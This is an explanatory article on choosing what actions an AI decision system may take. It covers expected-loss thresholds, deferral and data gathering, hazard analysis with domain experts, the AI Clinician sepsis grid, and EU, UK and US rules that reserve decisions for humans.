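# Designing what an AI decision system may do: deciding, advising experts, and gathering more data

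## What an action space is and what it can contain

The action space of an AI decision system is the set of actions the system may take on a case, such as a patient, a loan application or a pump due for inspection. Some systems decide cases without human involvement. Others advise a domain expert, someone with professional knowledge of the decision, such as a clinician, an underwriter or a plant operator. Many can also hand a case over or ask for more information before anyone decides. The designer chooses which of these actions to allow. This choice is separate from the choice of model, the trained program that turns data about a case into an estimate, so two organisations can buy the same model and allow it quite different actions.

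### Decision problems

Decision theory can describe such a choice compactly. A decision problem starts with the state, a fact that nobody knows for certain at the time of acting, such as whether a patient has a disease. Each possible state has a probability. The problem also includes a list of available actions and a loss, a number for how bad each action is in each state. Many papers use rewards or utilities instead, where higher is better, but that only flips the sign. *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (2024), a paper on controlled studies of decision-making, adds the signal, the information the decision-maker receives beforehand, such as a model's prediction.

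To compare actions, multiply the loss of an action in each state by the probability of that state, and add up the results. The total is the action's expected loss:

expected loss of action a = sum over all states s of p(s) × L(s, a)

The standard rule is to take the action with the lowest expected loss, called the Bayes act. *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) allows the action space and loss function to be essentially arbitrary, so the rule finds the best action on any list a designer supplies, but it doesn't show whether a better action is missing from the list.

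A model's output becomes a decision only when somebody attaches actions to it. Suppose a forecast puts the chance of frost on a road tonight at 30%. A council with gritting lorries weighs wasted salt against accidents and may well send the lorries out. A cyclist who could take the bus tomorrow has different actions and losses, and may sensibly ignore the same forecast. *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (2023) treats forecasting itself as a decision problem, in which the action is to report a probability and the report is scored by a rule such as squared error. That score measures the forecast's accuracy and does not depend on whether anyone gritted the road.

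Actions can match states one for one, as in AI-assisted diagnosis, where each possible answer names a possible condition, but they don't have to. If a clinic distinguishes a dozen conditions but has only three places to send patients, its action space has three members.

### Kinds of action

A direct decision settles a case without a person approving it first. A spam filter makes one every time it moves a message to the junk folder.

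A recommendation proposes an action to someone else, who makes the decision, as when a navigation app suggests a route to a driver. A prediction estimates a fact or a probability without proposing an action, as when a weather app gives the chance of rain. The two can be hard to tell apart in practice, since a score of 92 out of 100 next to a job applicant's name strongly suggests what to do. The difference still matters because the designer chooses the losses and the threshold behind a recommendation, whereas the reader of a prediction has to supply both.

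Deferral, often called escalation in deployed systems, means handing the case to an expert instead of deciding it. For example, when a customer scans a bottle of wine, a self-checkout till defers by calling a member of staff.

Auxiliary actions improve a later decision without settling the case themselves. The most important is data acquisition, which obtains new information. For example, a bank's fraud system might text a cardholder to ask whether a payment is genuine before deciding whether to block the card. Moving an urgent case to the top of a specialist's queue is also an auxiliary action, although it yields no new information.

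Papers formalise these distinctions somewhat differently. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) treats the recommendation and the decision as separate variables. In its hiring example, a company's algorithm can output "hire", "do not hire" or no recommendation. A manager then decides, partly using private information that the algorithm doesn't observe directly. The designer controls only the recommendation, so the expected loss of recommending "hire" depends on how managers respond to it. *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* (2023) puts forms of help in the action space. The system might show a model's prediction on one case and leave the person unaided on another. Each form of help has its own cost, set by domain experts.

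Authors use the word "abstain" for several of these things. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) includes abstention in the action space to represent collecting more data, with a two-stage medical diagnosis as its example. The hiring paper's empty recommendation is also a kind of abstention, but the manager then has to make an active decision without advice or new data. When a specification contains the word, it is useful to ask who acts next and with what information.

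### The same model with different actions

Suppose a model that estimates the probability that a loan applicant will default overestimates it for people who have recently moved to the country. If the lender lets the system approve or decline applications, it declines creditworthy newcomers, and employees may never see their files. If the system can only approve an application or pass it to an underwriter, the same error makes those applicants wait and takes up underwriters' time. If the system shows underwriters the score on every file, the harm depends on how closely they follow it, which the lender cannot learn from the model's accuracy figures.

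So testing the model's accuracy alone cannot establish the system's risk. The action space determines which errors affect people directly, which ones someone has a chance to catch, and how easily anyone can reverse them. Removing direct decisions moves part of the risk to the underwriter, who may be overloaded or may agree with whatever the screen shows, so it does not make the system safe.

An action space can also cause harm by being too small. *Fairness and Sequential Decision Making* (Nashed, Svegliato and Blodgett, 2023) describes a power plant that supplies several neighbourhoods. The plant is meant to supply power cheaply, avoid outages and keep little surplus in its batteries. It controls demand by raising or lowering the price, and if demand still exceeds capacity, it can cut off any combination of neighbourhoods. If the designers had allowed only a high and a low price, customers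 would pay the high price whenever a normal price would have been best but the low one would not work, because the optimiser cannot choose an option that is missing from its model. Dividing the neighbourhoods too coarsely causes similar harm, because cutting off one large district also cuts off people who would have kept their power under a finer division.

Nashed and colleagues point out that the remedy is a more complex model, which takes more computation. With two price moves and every combination of n neighbourhoods, the plant has 2 × 2ⁿ actions, which is 64 for five neighbourhoods and 2,048 for ten. A designer has to leave some actions out, and those deserve as much scrutiny as the ones included. *Addressing the Synergy Gap* (Turchi, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) lists the match between a system's decision space and the real problem among the things that designers of human-AI systems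 should always check.

### Levels of automation

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles, including how an operator's task changes with the degree of automation. The ten-level scale of automation associated with their names runs from a person doing everything, through a computer suggesting options or acting after approval, to a computer acting without consulting anyone.

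Later scales are shorter. Endsley and Kiris proposed one with five levels in 1995, and MITRE, an American research organisation, describes it in a paper on aviation. At the lowest level, the human decides and acts alone. With "decision support", the system makes suggestions, but the human still decides and acts. Under "consensual AI", the system decides and acts once the human agrees, while under "monitored AI" it acts unless the human vetoes. Under full automation, the human has nothing to do. For an action space, the most important boundary is between consent and veto. A system that waits for consent is in effect making a recommendation and then carrying it out, whereas one subject only to a veto makes direct decisions, because the action still happens if the supervisor is busy or asleep.

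A single ladder of automation levels assigns one level to a whole job, even when the job has several parts. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the job into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying out the action. Designers can automate each to a different degree. In a hospital, a machine might automatically collect blood results and calculate a risk score, leave the choice of treatment entirely to a doctor, and then automatically send the prescription to the pharmacy. Calling that system "semi-automated" would not tell a safety reviewer which functions the machine performs and which the doctor does.

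The four functions correspond fairly well to the kinds of action. Data acquisition falls under the first function and prediction under the second. Recommendations and direct decisions both fall under the third, at different degrees of automation. A list of actions is still needed, because two fully automated lending systems have the same level of automation even if one may only approve loans and the other may also call in debts.

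Parasuraman and colleagues also argued that automation changes human activity rather than merely replacing it. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke (2025), in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, apply that idea to current AI tools. They describe a spectrum with four example tiers. In the lowest, the human keeps full control, perhaps with software that asks probing questions. In the second, AI lays out evidence for and against several hypotheses without recommending any. In the third, the system completes its own analysis and selects an answer for a human supervisor, and in the highest it decides with minimal human intervention. They argue that designers who mean to support a decision often automate it by accident, because an expert who is shown an answer and an explanation at the start checks the system's reasoning instead of doing their own.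 Their short workshop paper draws on earlier studies and reports no new experiment, so it identifies a plausible danger but doesn't measure its size.

Researchers dispute how well any of these scales predicts real performance. In a reply to comments by David Kaber, a fellow human-factors researcher, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed with him that models built on human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that predictions often differ from real-life observations. The scales work well for describing who does what, but they are a poor basis for promising that a given level will produce a given accuracy or workload.

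### An eye-screening example

In an invented example, a clinic photographs the back of each patient's eye, and a model estimates the probability p that the patient has a sight-threatening disease. The system has two possible actions, which are to discharge the patient or refer them to a hospital. A missed disease has a loss of 100, a needless referral has a loss of 10, and a correct action has a loss of 0. The units are arbitrary, and the numbers don't come from a clinical study.

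| Action | Loss if disease is present | Loss if disease is absent | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge | 100 | 0 | 100p |
| Refer | 0 | 10 | 10(1 − p) |

Referring is better when its expected loss is the smaller of the two:

10(1 − p) < 100p

10 < 110p

p > 10/110, or about 9.1%

This probability is the threshold at which the best action changes from discharge to referral. A patient at 5% has an expected loss of 5 if discharged and 9.5 if referred, so the system discharges the patient. At 20%, the expected losses are 20 and 8, so the system refers the patient.

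The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two losses. Multiplying both by 1,000 leaves it unchanged, but raising only the loss for a missed disease from 100 to 1,000 lowers it to 10/1,010, or about 1%. A threshold of 50% is right only if a missed disease and a needless referral are equally bad.

The difference is large even in a small clinic. Suppose the model gives 800 of 1,000 patients a 1% probability of disease and the other 200 a 21% probability. If these probabilities are calibrated, meaning that the disease occurs in each group as often as the model estimates, the first group contains 8 people with the disease and the second 42. With the 9.1% threshold, the system discharges the first group and refers the second. The 8 missed cases cost 800 and the 158 needless referrals cost 1,580, for a total of 2,380. With a 50% threshold, the system discharges everybody, which the clinic could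 do without a model, and the 50 missed cases cost 5,000.

Losses also show which of a model's errors matter. For a patient whose true risk is 15%, an output of 40% is off by 25 points but adds no loss, because the system refers the patient anyway. An output of 5% is off by only 10 points, but it leads the system to discharge the patient, at an expected loss of 15 instead of the 8.5 for a referral. *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* generalizes this by grading a reported probability on the loss from the action that looks best under it, so a model's grade depends on the action space.

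If the clinic always takes the better of the two actions, its expected loss is highest at the threshold, where discharging and referring both have an expected loss of about 9.1. Any further action, such as asking an expert or running another test, would add a row to the table, and it could help patients near the threshold most.

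## Listing the actions and their hazards with domain experts

The eye clinic's table of losses covers only the actions listed in its rows, so someone has to list the right actions before any calculation is useful. Developers rarely know the work well enough to write that list alone. The people who make the decision today know which options they really use, and they have usually seen some of them go wrong.

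### Mapping how people decide now

The first step is to find out what people do now. Cohen, Kim and colleagues (2024) tried out a design method, *PADTHAI-MM*, on a tool for intelligence analysts. The method begins with interviews, focus groups and surveys, and then breaks the work into tasks. For each task, the team decides what error rate it could accept and considers what a poor output would lead to.

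Interviews often miss things that people do without thinking. In *Constraint-Driven Context Engineering*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe three projects at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. In one, on care plans for chronic diseases, they interviewed clinicians and took part in the meetings where clinicians from several disciplines agree on a plan. In another, on marking practice exams, they visited schools and tutoring centres to see how teachers award marks.

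The list of actions should include informal ones. A doctor may wait an hour and look again, or ask a colleague in the corridor. An underwriter may put a file aside until a missing payslip arrives. Written procedures seldom mention these options, so a system that copies those procedures will lack them.

*Practical Challenges for Ethical AI* (2019), a white paper from Australia's Gradient Institute, describes a hypothetical case in which an automated system lacks an action that human operators take. A pensioner whose partner has just died, and who has had to pay for the funeral, rings a company's call centre to ask for more time to pay a bill. The company's rules forbid an extension, but a human operator may well grant one anyway. If the company then automates the call centre from its written rules, the system will refuse the extension, even though nobody decided to stop helping bereaved customers.

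Asking staff to describe the rules would not have uncovered this action. It is better to ask them when they last broke a rule and why, preferably without their manager in the room. Instead of giving the system unlimited discretion to grant extensions, the designers could write bereavement into the rules, or pass callers who describe hardship to an operator who can still make exceptions. *De-Risking Automated Decisions* (Caetano, Davis and colleagues, 2022), a later guide from the same institute, warns that replacing front-line staff with an AI system removes all discretion in dealing with customers, so someone has to restore it deliberately.

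### Stating objectives and listing candidates

The team also has to state the decision's aim in measurable terms, and the measure can differ from the real aim. Gradient Institute describes an American algorithm that selected patients for a special care programme by predicting the cost of their treatment, as a stand-in for their health risk. Sick Black patients tended to cost less to treat, probably because they had poorer access to care, so the algorithm denied them special care more often than it denied white patients with the same risk.

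Caetano and colleagues offer a suitability questionnaire for this stage, before anyone spends money on development. Three of its seven questions are critical:

- Can the organisation measure how well the system meets its goal?
- Are there well-defined constraints on the system's behaviour?
- Can the organisation detect unintended side effects?

A large amount of good data is recommended but not critical. The other three questions are whether the system has to infer cause and effect, whether its environment changes quickly, and whether people will need explanations of its decisions. A yes to any of these is a reason for caution.

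The list of candidate actions then includes everything on the map, official or not, and anything practical only for a machine, such as rechecking every account each night. Waiting, deferring and asking for information each need their own entry.

It helps to discuss the actions with experts one at a time. For *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (2026), researchers asked five clinicians about five possible uses of AI in sepsis care. Sepsis is a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. The clinicians were sceptical about help with the first fluids and antibiotics in a simple case, where they already follow a protocol. They were more open to help with later fluids, steroids and the choice of vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. Five people are too few to establish what clinicians in general want, but asking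 only about "AI for sepsis" would have missed this difference.

### Asking how each action could cause harm

Safety engineers have two established methods that suit a list of actions. One is HAZOP (hazard and operability study), which comes from the chemical industry. A team goes through a plant's design piece by piece and applies guide words such as "no", "more", "less", "reverse" and "late" to what each part should do. For example, the team applies "less" to a flow of coolant by asking what could reduce the flow and what would happen next.

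STPA, or System-Theoretic Process Analysis, is a method that Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It starts from control actions, the commands that a controller gives to whatever it controls. Analysts look for harm in four situations:

- The controller fails to give a command that the situation needs.
- It gives a command that is unsafe in the situation.
- It gives a command too early, too late or in the wrong order.
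- It stops an action too soon or continues it too long.

STPA can find hazards in a system whose parts all work as designed, as is usually the case when software correctly follows a bad rule. HAZOP's guide words "more" and "less" are a useful addition when an action has an amount, such as a dose or a credit limit.

The team can ask experts what happens if the AI decision system takes each action wrongly, omits it, takes it late or continues it too long. The table applies these questions to the call centre's bill extension, with invented answers.

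| If the system grants an extension... | Possible harm | Change to the action space |
|---|---|---|
| wrongly | A customer with no prospect of paying falls deeper into debt | Bound the action: at most 30 days, and only on small bills |
| never, although the caller needs one | A bereaved pensioner goes without heating to pay the bill | Add an action: pass the call to an operator who can make exceptions |
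| late | The customer has already paid a late fee | Add an action: suspend fees while a request is open |
| again and again | Extensions hide a debt that needs a repayment plan | Remove an action: no second extension without a debt specialist |

Removing an action makes sense when experts cannot describe a case in which the system should take it on its own. Limiting the action is better when it is safe only within a certain range. The team needs to add an action when every existing one harms somebody. The team asks the same questions about each new action, because passing a call to an operator does little good if the queue is two hours long.

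One useful addition is a provisional decision. Wherever mistakes are likely, Caetano and colleagues recommend showing people the data and a preliminary decision while they can still correct it. For example, a British motorist received a fine because a number-plate camera system mistook the text on someone's T-shirt for a number plate. The motorist could see the photographs and have the fine cancelled by phone before paying.

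For software agents that analyse data, *Agentic Dashboards* (Lee, Kuo and Ma, 2026) similarly recommends that designers agree the limits of an agent's autonomy with domain experts and make consequential decisions visible and reversible. The paper adds that written instructions may not be enough to enforce a limit, so some limits must be enforced in program code.

Caetano and colleagues' harms questionnaire broadens the search for hazards. It covers the system's purpose, the behaviour it rewards, how many people it affects and how often. It also covers the most significant harms and the worst conceivable one, however unlikely, from both single and repeated interactions. Most questions include a prompt to consider disadvantaged groups separately. Repeated interactions matter for the pensioner, who might cope with one refusal but not with one every month. The questionnaire treats the system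 as a whole, so a team will learn more by answering it for each action. Caetano and colleagues caution that it cannot replace a proper legal and ethical analysis, and that organisations have incentives to underestimate their own risks.

### Eliciting the losses

Few clinicians can say what loss a missed disease should have, but most can answer a question about a trade. In the eye clinic, the designer might ask how many needless referrals an expert would accept to avoid one missed case. If the answer is r, a needless referral can have a loss of 1 and a missed case a loss of r. By the same calculation as before, referring is then better when:

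p > 1/(1 + r)

An answer of 10 gives the threshold of 9.1% from the original example. An answer of 50 lowers it to 2.0%, and an answer of 4 raises it to 20%.

The designer should then test the answer on cases. To be consistent, an expert who said 50 should refer a patient with a 3% risk. If she wouldn't, she may have considered only the afternoon wasted on a needless referral and forgotten the weeks of worry before it.

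To score an outcome between the best and the worst, the designer can ask the expert a question that decision theorists call a standard gamble. Suppose the clinic adds the action "photograph again in three months", so that some patients start treatment three months late. A correct action has a loss of 0, and a missed disease has a loss of 100. The designer asks the expert to compare a guaranteed three-month delay with a gamble in which the clinic misses the disease entirely with probability q and otherwise treats it on time. If the expert finds the two equally bad when q is 20%, the delay has a loss of 20.

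Experts will give different ratios, but the differences often don't change the decisions. The clinic has two groups of patients, at 1% and 21% risk, and every whole-number ratio from 4 to 98 leads it to discharge the first group and refer the second. An expert who says 10 and one who says 60 therefore don't need to agree.

Some people find it easier to choose between consequences. Referring only the higher-risk group means 8 missed cases and 158 needless referrals, while referring everybody means no missed cases and 950 needless referrals. A manager who prefers the first option would rather miss 8 cases than make 792 more needless referrals, which implies that they consider a missed case less than 99 times as bad as a needless referral. Caetano and colleagues describe software "control panels" that convert a manager's choice between impacts into settings for the system, although they considered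 the tools immature in 2022.

Nashed and colleagues point out that a single scale of losses also converts every outcome into the same unit no matter whom it affects, and that philosophers dispute whether anyone can do this in a principled way. In the clinic, a missed disease harms the patient, while the hospital bears much of the cost of a referral. They also find that designers of such models often rely on instinct and don't write down their reasons. A record of who supplied each number, and why, at least lets someone challenge it later.

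### The AI Clinician's 25 actions

The AI Clinician, a research system from Imperial College London, recommends treatment for adults with sepsis in intensive care. Doctors give these patients intravenous fluids and, if blood pressure stays too low, vasopressors, but they disagree about the best balance between the two.

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, used reinforcement learning, which searches for the actions that lead to the highest total reward. Their system learned from hospital records, not from experiments on patients. According to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), the training data came from 17,083 patients in Boston. The developers split each patient's stay into four-hour blocks and grouped the blocks into 750 states.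 They modeled treatment as a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the present state and the action. They measured each treatment's average return on a scale from −100 to +100, reflecting survival after 90 days, then calculated which treatment had the highest return in each state.

The action space was a grid of five fluid levels by five vasopressor levels, or 25 combinations. *medR* (2026), a later study with a grid of the same size, explains how these levels are usually set. One level means no drug, and the other four divide the recorded doses into quarters. The cutoffs therefore come from past prescribing and may not match any medical boundary.

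Komorowski and colleagues estimated that the system's choices were better on average than the clinicians'. In a separate group of patients, mortality was lowest when the clinicians' doses matched the system's. This correlation could arise if clinicians and the system agreed more often about patients who were easier to treat.

The grid is coarse in both dose and time. Its top fluid band covers everything above 240 ml an hour, which is nearly a litre over four hours, and its top vasopressor band also has no upper limit. A recommendation for either top band therefore leaves the doctor with a very wide range of doses. Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, note that the model could also recommend a sudden change in vasopressor dose, contrary to usual practice, because it does not use earlier states. The grid allows a jump from the top band to zero in a single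 step. A designer could prevent this by defining the actions as changes from the current dose, or by limiting how far the dose may move in one step.

The AI Clinician's grid leaves out some useful actions. It can recommend giving no more fluid, but it cannot recommend diuretics, which remove excess fluid from the body. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026), a later study of sepsis decisions, includes them. Habli and colleagues note that hospitals cannot electronically record some fluid losses, so the system might recommend more fluid for a patient who a doctor can see already has too much. The grid also has no action for deferring to the doctor or asking for a test.

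A finer grid would need more data. Splitting each of the four bands in two gives nine levels per drug and 81 combinations. With 750 states, the number of state-action pairs rises from 18,750 to 60,750, while the number of patients stays the same. Some combinations already have few records. *A Reinforcement Learning Model for Optimal Treatment Strategies in Intensive Care* found that clinicians avoided vasopressors about 85% of the time, so the 20 combinations that include a vasopressor account for roughly 15% of the recorded decisions.

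Experts can help decide where to divide the doses into bands. If they would accept a dose at one end of a band but reject a dose at the other end for the same patient, the band is too wide. If they would treat two neighbouring bands alike, the designer can merge them and save data for a more useful split. If experts want a division that the records cannot support, the system can recommend the broad band and leave the exact dose to the doctor.

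### Turning clinicians' hazards into penalties

Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, applied a safety method for machine learning called AMLAS to the AI Clinician. They used expert opinion and medical literature to define four hazards, which cover giving too little or too much of each drug. They then counted how often the doctors in the records had taken these hazardous actions.

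| Hazard | Situations in the records | Doctors took the hazardous action |
|---|---|---|
| Little or no fluid and no vasopressor, despite low blood pressure | 29,089 | 54% |
| Maximum vasopressor, despite high blood pressure | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| No fluid, despite low blood pressure and low pressure in the central veins | 661 | 54% |
| Maximum fluid, despite normal blood pressure and signs of excess fluid | 9,409 | 37% |

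The original AI Clinician chose the hazardous action less often than doctors for three of the hazards, though the difference was not statistically significant for the third one in the table.

Festor and colleagues then retrained the system with a penalty of 30 points for every decision that met one of the definitions. They chose this number by trial and error to be large enough to change the system's behaviour, so it is not based on any clinician's view of how bad the hazards are. If the scale still ran from −100 for death to +100 for survival, the penalty for one hazardous decision was 15% of the difference between the two.

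Across 984,269 decision points, the doctors had taken 21,489 hazardous actions. The original system recommended 20,079 and the retrained one 18,929, which is 12% fewer than the doctors but only about 6% fewer than the original system. The penalty discouraged hazardous actions, but the system could still recommend them. A rule blocking them in the four situations would have brought the number to zero, but it would also have applied to patients with a good reason for unusual treatment, such as some people with bleeding around the brain who need high blood pressure.

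Festor and colleagues made these counts on the training data. They also used the old records to estimate the value of each way of choosing treatments. The retrained system scored 90, the original 99.5 and the doctors 0. They caution that the penalties lower the retrained system's score, so it is not directly comparable with the original's. They did not measure whether avoiding the hazards improved patients' outcomes.

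The first row of the table also gives some reason to doubt the definitions. When doctors do something "hazardous" in more than half of the relevant situations, they may be making mistakes, or the definition may omit something they knew. Festor and colleagues found that the untreated patients tended to be less ill in other respects, so doctors may have tolerated their low blood pressure. Some patients near the end of life also remained in the data, despite efforts to exclude them.

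All four hazards concern the dose at a single moment, so none covers a late change or an abrupt stop. Yet Habli, a co-author of both papers, had described the danger of sudden vasopressor changes two years earlier. Asking STPA's questions about timing would have led the team directly to this danger. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that the list for a finished system would need more hazards, such as giving large amounts of fluid to patients with heart failure.

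### What followed

In an early criticism of the system, *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter and colleagues (2019) challenged the original paper. The system's developers published a more detailed account of their work the same year.

*Passive evaluation in operational environment of the AI Clinician decision support system* describes a trial run that Imperial College London later planned in four intensive care units to check that the software ran reliably in real time. According to MedPath's registry entry for the study, the doctors on duty do not see the recommendations in the first stage but do in the second. MedPath's *AI Clinician XP2 Pilot Study* describes a follow-up in which doctors judge whether each suggested dose is appropriate and say whether they would intervene if a machine were about to give it automatically. This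 last question is useful for any action list, because an expert may accept an action as a recommendation but not as a direct decision.

Other researchers have tried putting clinical knowledge into the learning itself. *A value-based deep reinforcement learning model with human expertise in optimal treatment* (2023) reports that a system trained only on data chose higher vasopressor doses than clinicians did, and that adding human expertise lowered the doses in mild sepsis.

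The grid has outlasted the system built on it, and *ClinSDT* (2026) still uses the 25 combinations and four-hour blocks. Keeping them makes new algorithms easier to compare with old ones, but each new study then has the same missing actions and open-ended top bands. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (2026), a review, concludes that most research on AI for fluid treatment still relies on past patient records, and that unsupervised use would need stronger evidence.

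### How consultation fails

Domain experts often join a project late. Utah's medical licensing board made this complaint about an AI system for renewing prescriptions. Xu and colleagues report that their partners typically came to them with a working but generic system. By then, the system already has its categories and actions, and changing them costs money.

Early interviews would not have found everything, though. In Xu and colleagues' third project, an audit office wanted to predict which of 128 local councils were heading for financial distress. The first model exposed inconsistencies in the auditors' past assessments, which had confused running short of cash soon with being unable to balance the books in the long run. A council with the first problem may need a loan, which could make the second worse. The auditors revised their criteria, and the next model's predictions matched their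 judgments more closely. That doesn't prove the predictions are right, but the episode is a good reason to show experts a rough model early and leave time to change the list of actions and hazards.

Xu and colleagues found that even clinicians in the same discipline disagree, partly because they have treated different patients. Averaging experts' answers can produce a rule that none of them would follow. It is better to find out whether they disagree about facts, which evidence might settle, or about losses, which someone with the authority must decide. If they disagree about where to set a cut-off, the team can test several. Festor and colleagues did this for blood pressure, because medicine has no agreed cut-off for "low" or "high". If experts still disagree about a type of case, that is a strong reason to defer such cases to a person.

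Sometimes the team leaves out experts it needs. Habli and colleagues note that in intensive care, doctors set the overall plan while nurses manage the minute-by-minute changes. Nurses are therefore well placed to say what happens when a dose changes late or stops abruptly, but none of the five clinicians in the exercise on AI for sepsis was a nurse.

The people affected by the system are the easiest to forget, since they don't work for the organisation. Gradient Institute warns that objectives usually rely on overall performance, which can hide harm to minorities and disadvantaged groups. It urges designers to consider the experience of people the system may affect. Call-centre staff can describe the customers who call, but they know little about those who are too embarrassed to ring. A debt charity could tell the designers about those customers, and might suggest an action that operators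 would have missed, such as offering an extension to anyone who suddenly misses a payment after years of paying on time.

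## Checking which decisions the law reserves for a person

After agreeing on a list of actions with experts, a team still has to check which actions the law lets a system take alone. Some laws forbid the system from making a decision directly, so the team has to take that action off the list. Others allow it if the person affected can bring in a human, so the team has to add actions such as hearing an appeal. The rules vary by country and type of decision, and several changed in 2026, so a designer should get legal advice before building anything expensive.

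### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has restricted automated decisions about people since 2018. Its Article 22 covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. One example in the regulation is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* lists the exceptions. An organisation may make such a decision if the person explicitly consents, if it is necessary for a contract with them, or if EU or national law authorises it. An organisation that relies on consent or a contract must also let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A lender therefore needs to give refused applicants a way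 to reach an employee who can reverse the refusal.

The rules are stricter for health data. Suppose the eye clinic were in the EU and wanted its system to discharge patients automatically based on a photograph. It would need the patient's explicit consent or a law that authorises the practice for reasons of substantial public interest, because a contract with the patient would not be enough.

### When a score counts as the decision

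In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as the SCHUFA case, the EU's highest court, the CJEU, ruled on an arrangement in which a system produced only a score and somebody else made the decision. A designer might hope to avoid Article 22 with such an arrangement.

SCHUFA is a German company that supplies credit scores. A lender refused a loan to a woman, identified in the judgment as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. It told her the score and outlined its method, but refused to reveal the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

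The main dispute was whether a score could be a "decision". The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused the loan in almost all cases when a consumer's score was too low. The CJEU held that, in those circumstances, producing the score was itself an automated decision. Otherwise nobody would have to explain the refusal properly, because SCHUFA could reply that it had decided nothing, and the bank generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The Court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody complains.

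SCHUFA's score was only a prediction, so a system that recommends "refuse" is at least as likely to count as making a decision. Calling the output "advisory" in the contract is unlikely to help if users nearly always follow it. The Court relied on the German court's description of how strongly lenders drew on the scores, according to a 2023 commentary in Verfassungsblog, a blog on constitutional law. The legal status of an output can therefore depend on how people use it after the system is released.

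The Court did not set a percentage at which advice becomes a decision. A designer should measure how often users depart from the system's output, especially when the output is unfavourable to the person concerned. A low rate is a warning, but it isn't conclusive, because users may have good reasons to agree with an accurate model. The organisation then needs other evidence that users considered each case, such as notes on facts that the model lacked. The problem is harder for a company that sells scores, because how its customers use them affects its own legal position. As a condition of sale, it could require customers to report how often they depart from the scores.

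### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act applies to systems rather than individual decisions. Apart from its bans, its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many used in recruitment, credit scoring and medical devices. Article 14 requires human oversight of these systems, whether they make decisions or only advise.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits and notice when it malfunctions. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to halt the system in a safe state. These requirements are easy to meet for a system that sorts applications, but harder for one whose actions take effect immediately. A payment may be impossible to recover, so the designer might have the system hold it for an hour first. If a machine controlled a patient's vasopressor, stopping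 the drug abruptly would be dangerous, so a safe halt might mean keeping the current dose and calling a nurse.

Article 14 also requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. This is a modest requirement, since someone can know about the tendency and still give in to it. The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, where nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can lift this requirement in policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider two checks disproportionate.

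High-risk duties were due to start in August 2026 for most systems, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 law amending the Act, postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113* delays the whole section that contains Article 14. The GDPR's Article 22 already applies, so a lender gains no extra time to comply with it.

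### The UK's more permissive rule

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with four new articles, 22A to 22D. Since February 2026, organisations have generally been free to make significant decisions automatically if they provide safeguards. They must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. A British lender may therefore let its system refuse loans even when the refusals fit none of the EU's three exceptions. Tighter restrictions remain for health data and other sensitive categories, so a British eye clinic has much less freedom.

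Under the new articles, a decision is solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 22A*, a law firm's unofficial copy of the text. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate someone automatically, as in credit scoring. An underwriter who refuses a loan almost entirely because of a score will therefore find it harder to claim meaningful involvement than one who has also checked the applicant's payslips. The SCHUFA ruling does not bind British courts, but they may consider it.

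### Dismissals and medical denials in the United States

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22, but some of its laws cover particular decisions. On 30 September 2026, California's governor signed SB 947, nicknamed the "No Robo Bosses Act", which applies from 1 July 2027. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) forbids employers to rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If an employer relies "primarily" on a system's output, a human must corroborate the decision. The employer may not use the output if the reviewer cannot corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The employer must also tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on a system and that a human reviewed the decision.

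National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) points out that the law does not define "primarily relies", so courts will probably have to. In a lawsuit, once someone has shown that the employer used a system for the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. Keeping no record of the review would therefore be risky.

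National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* (2026) describes a system that reports an employee as chronically absent based on timecards. The reviewer checks the personnel file and finds that the employee is on protected leave, so the employer cannot use the output. But the law also allows a reviewer to corroborate a decision with the same data the system used, and rechecking the timecards would only show the same absences. A designer who wants the review to catch errors should require at least one piece of evidence that the system did not have.

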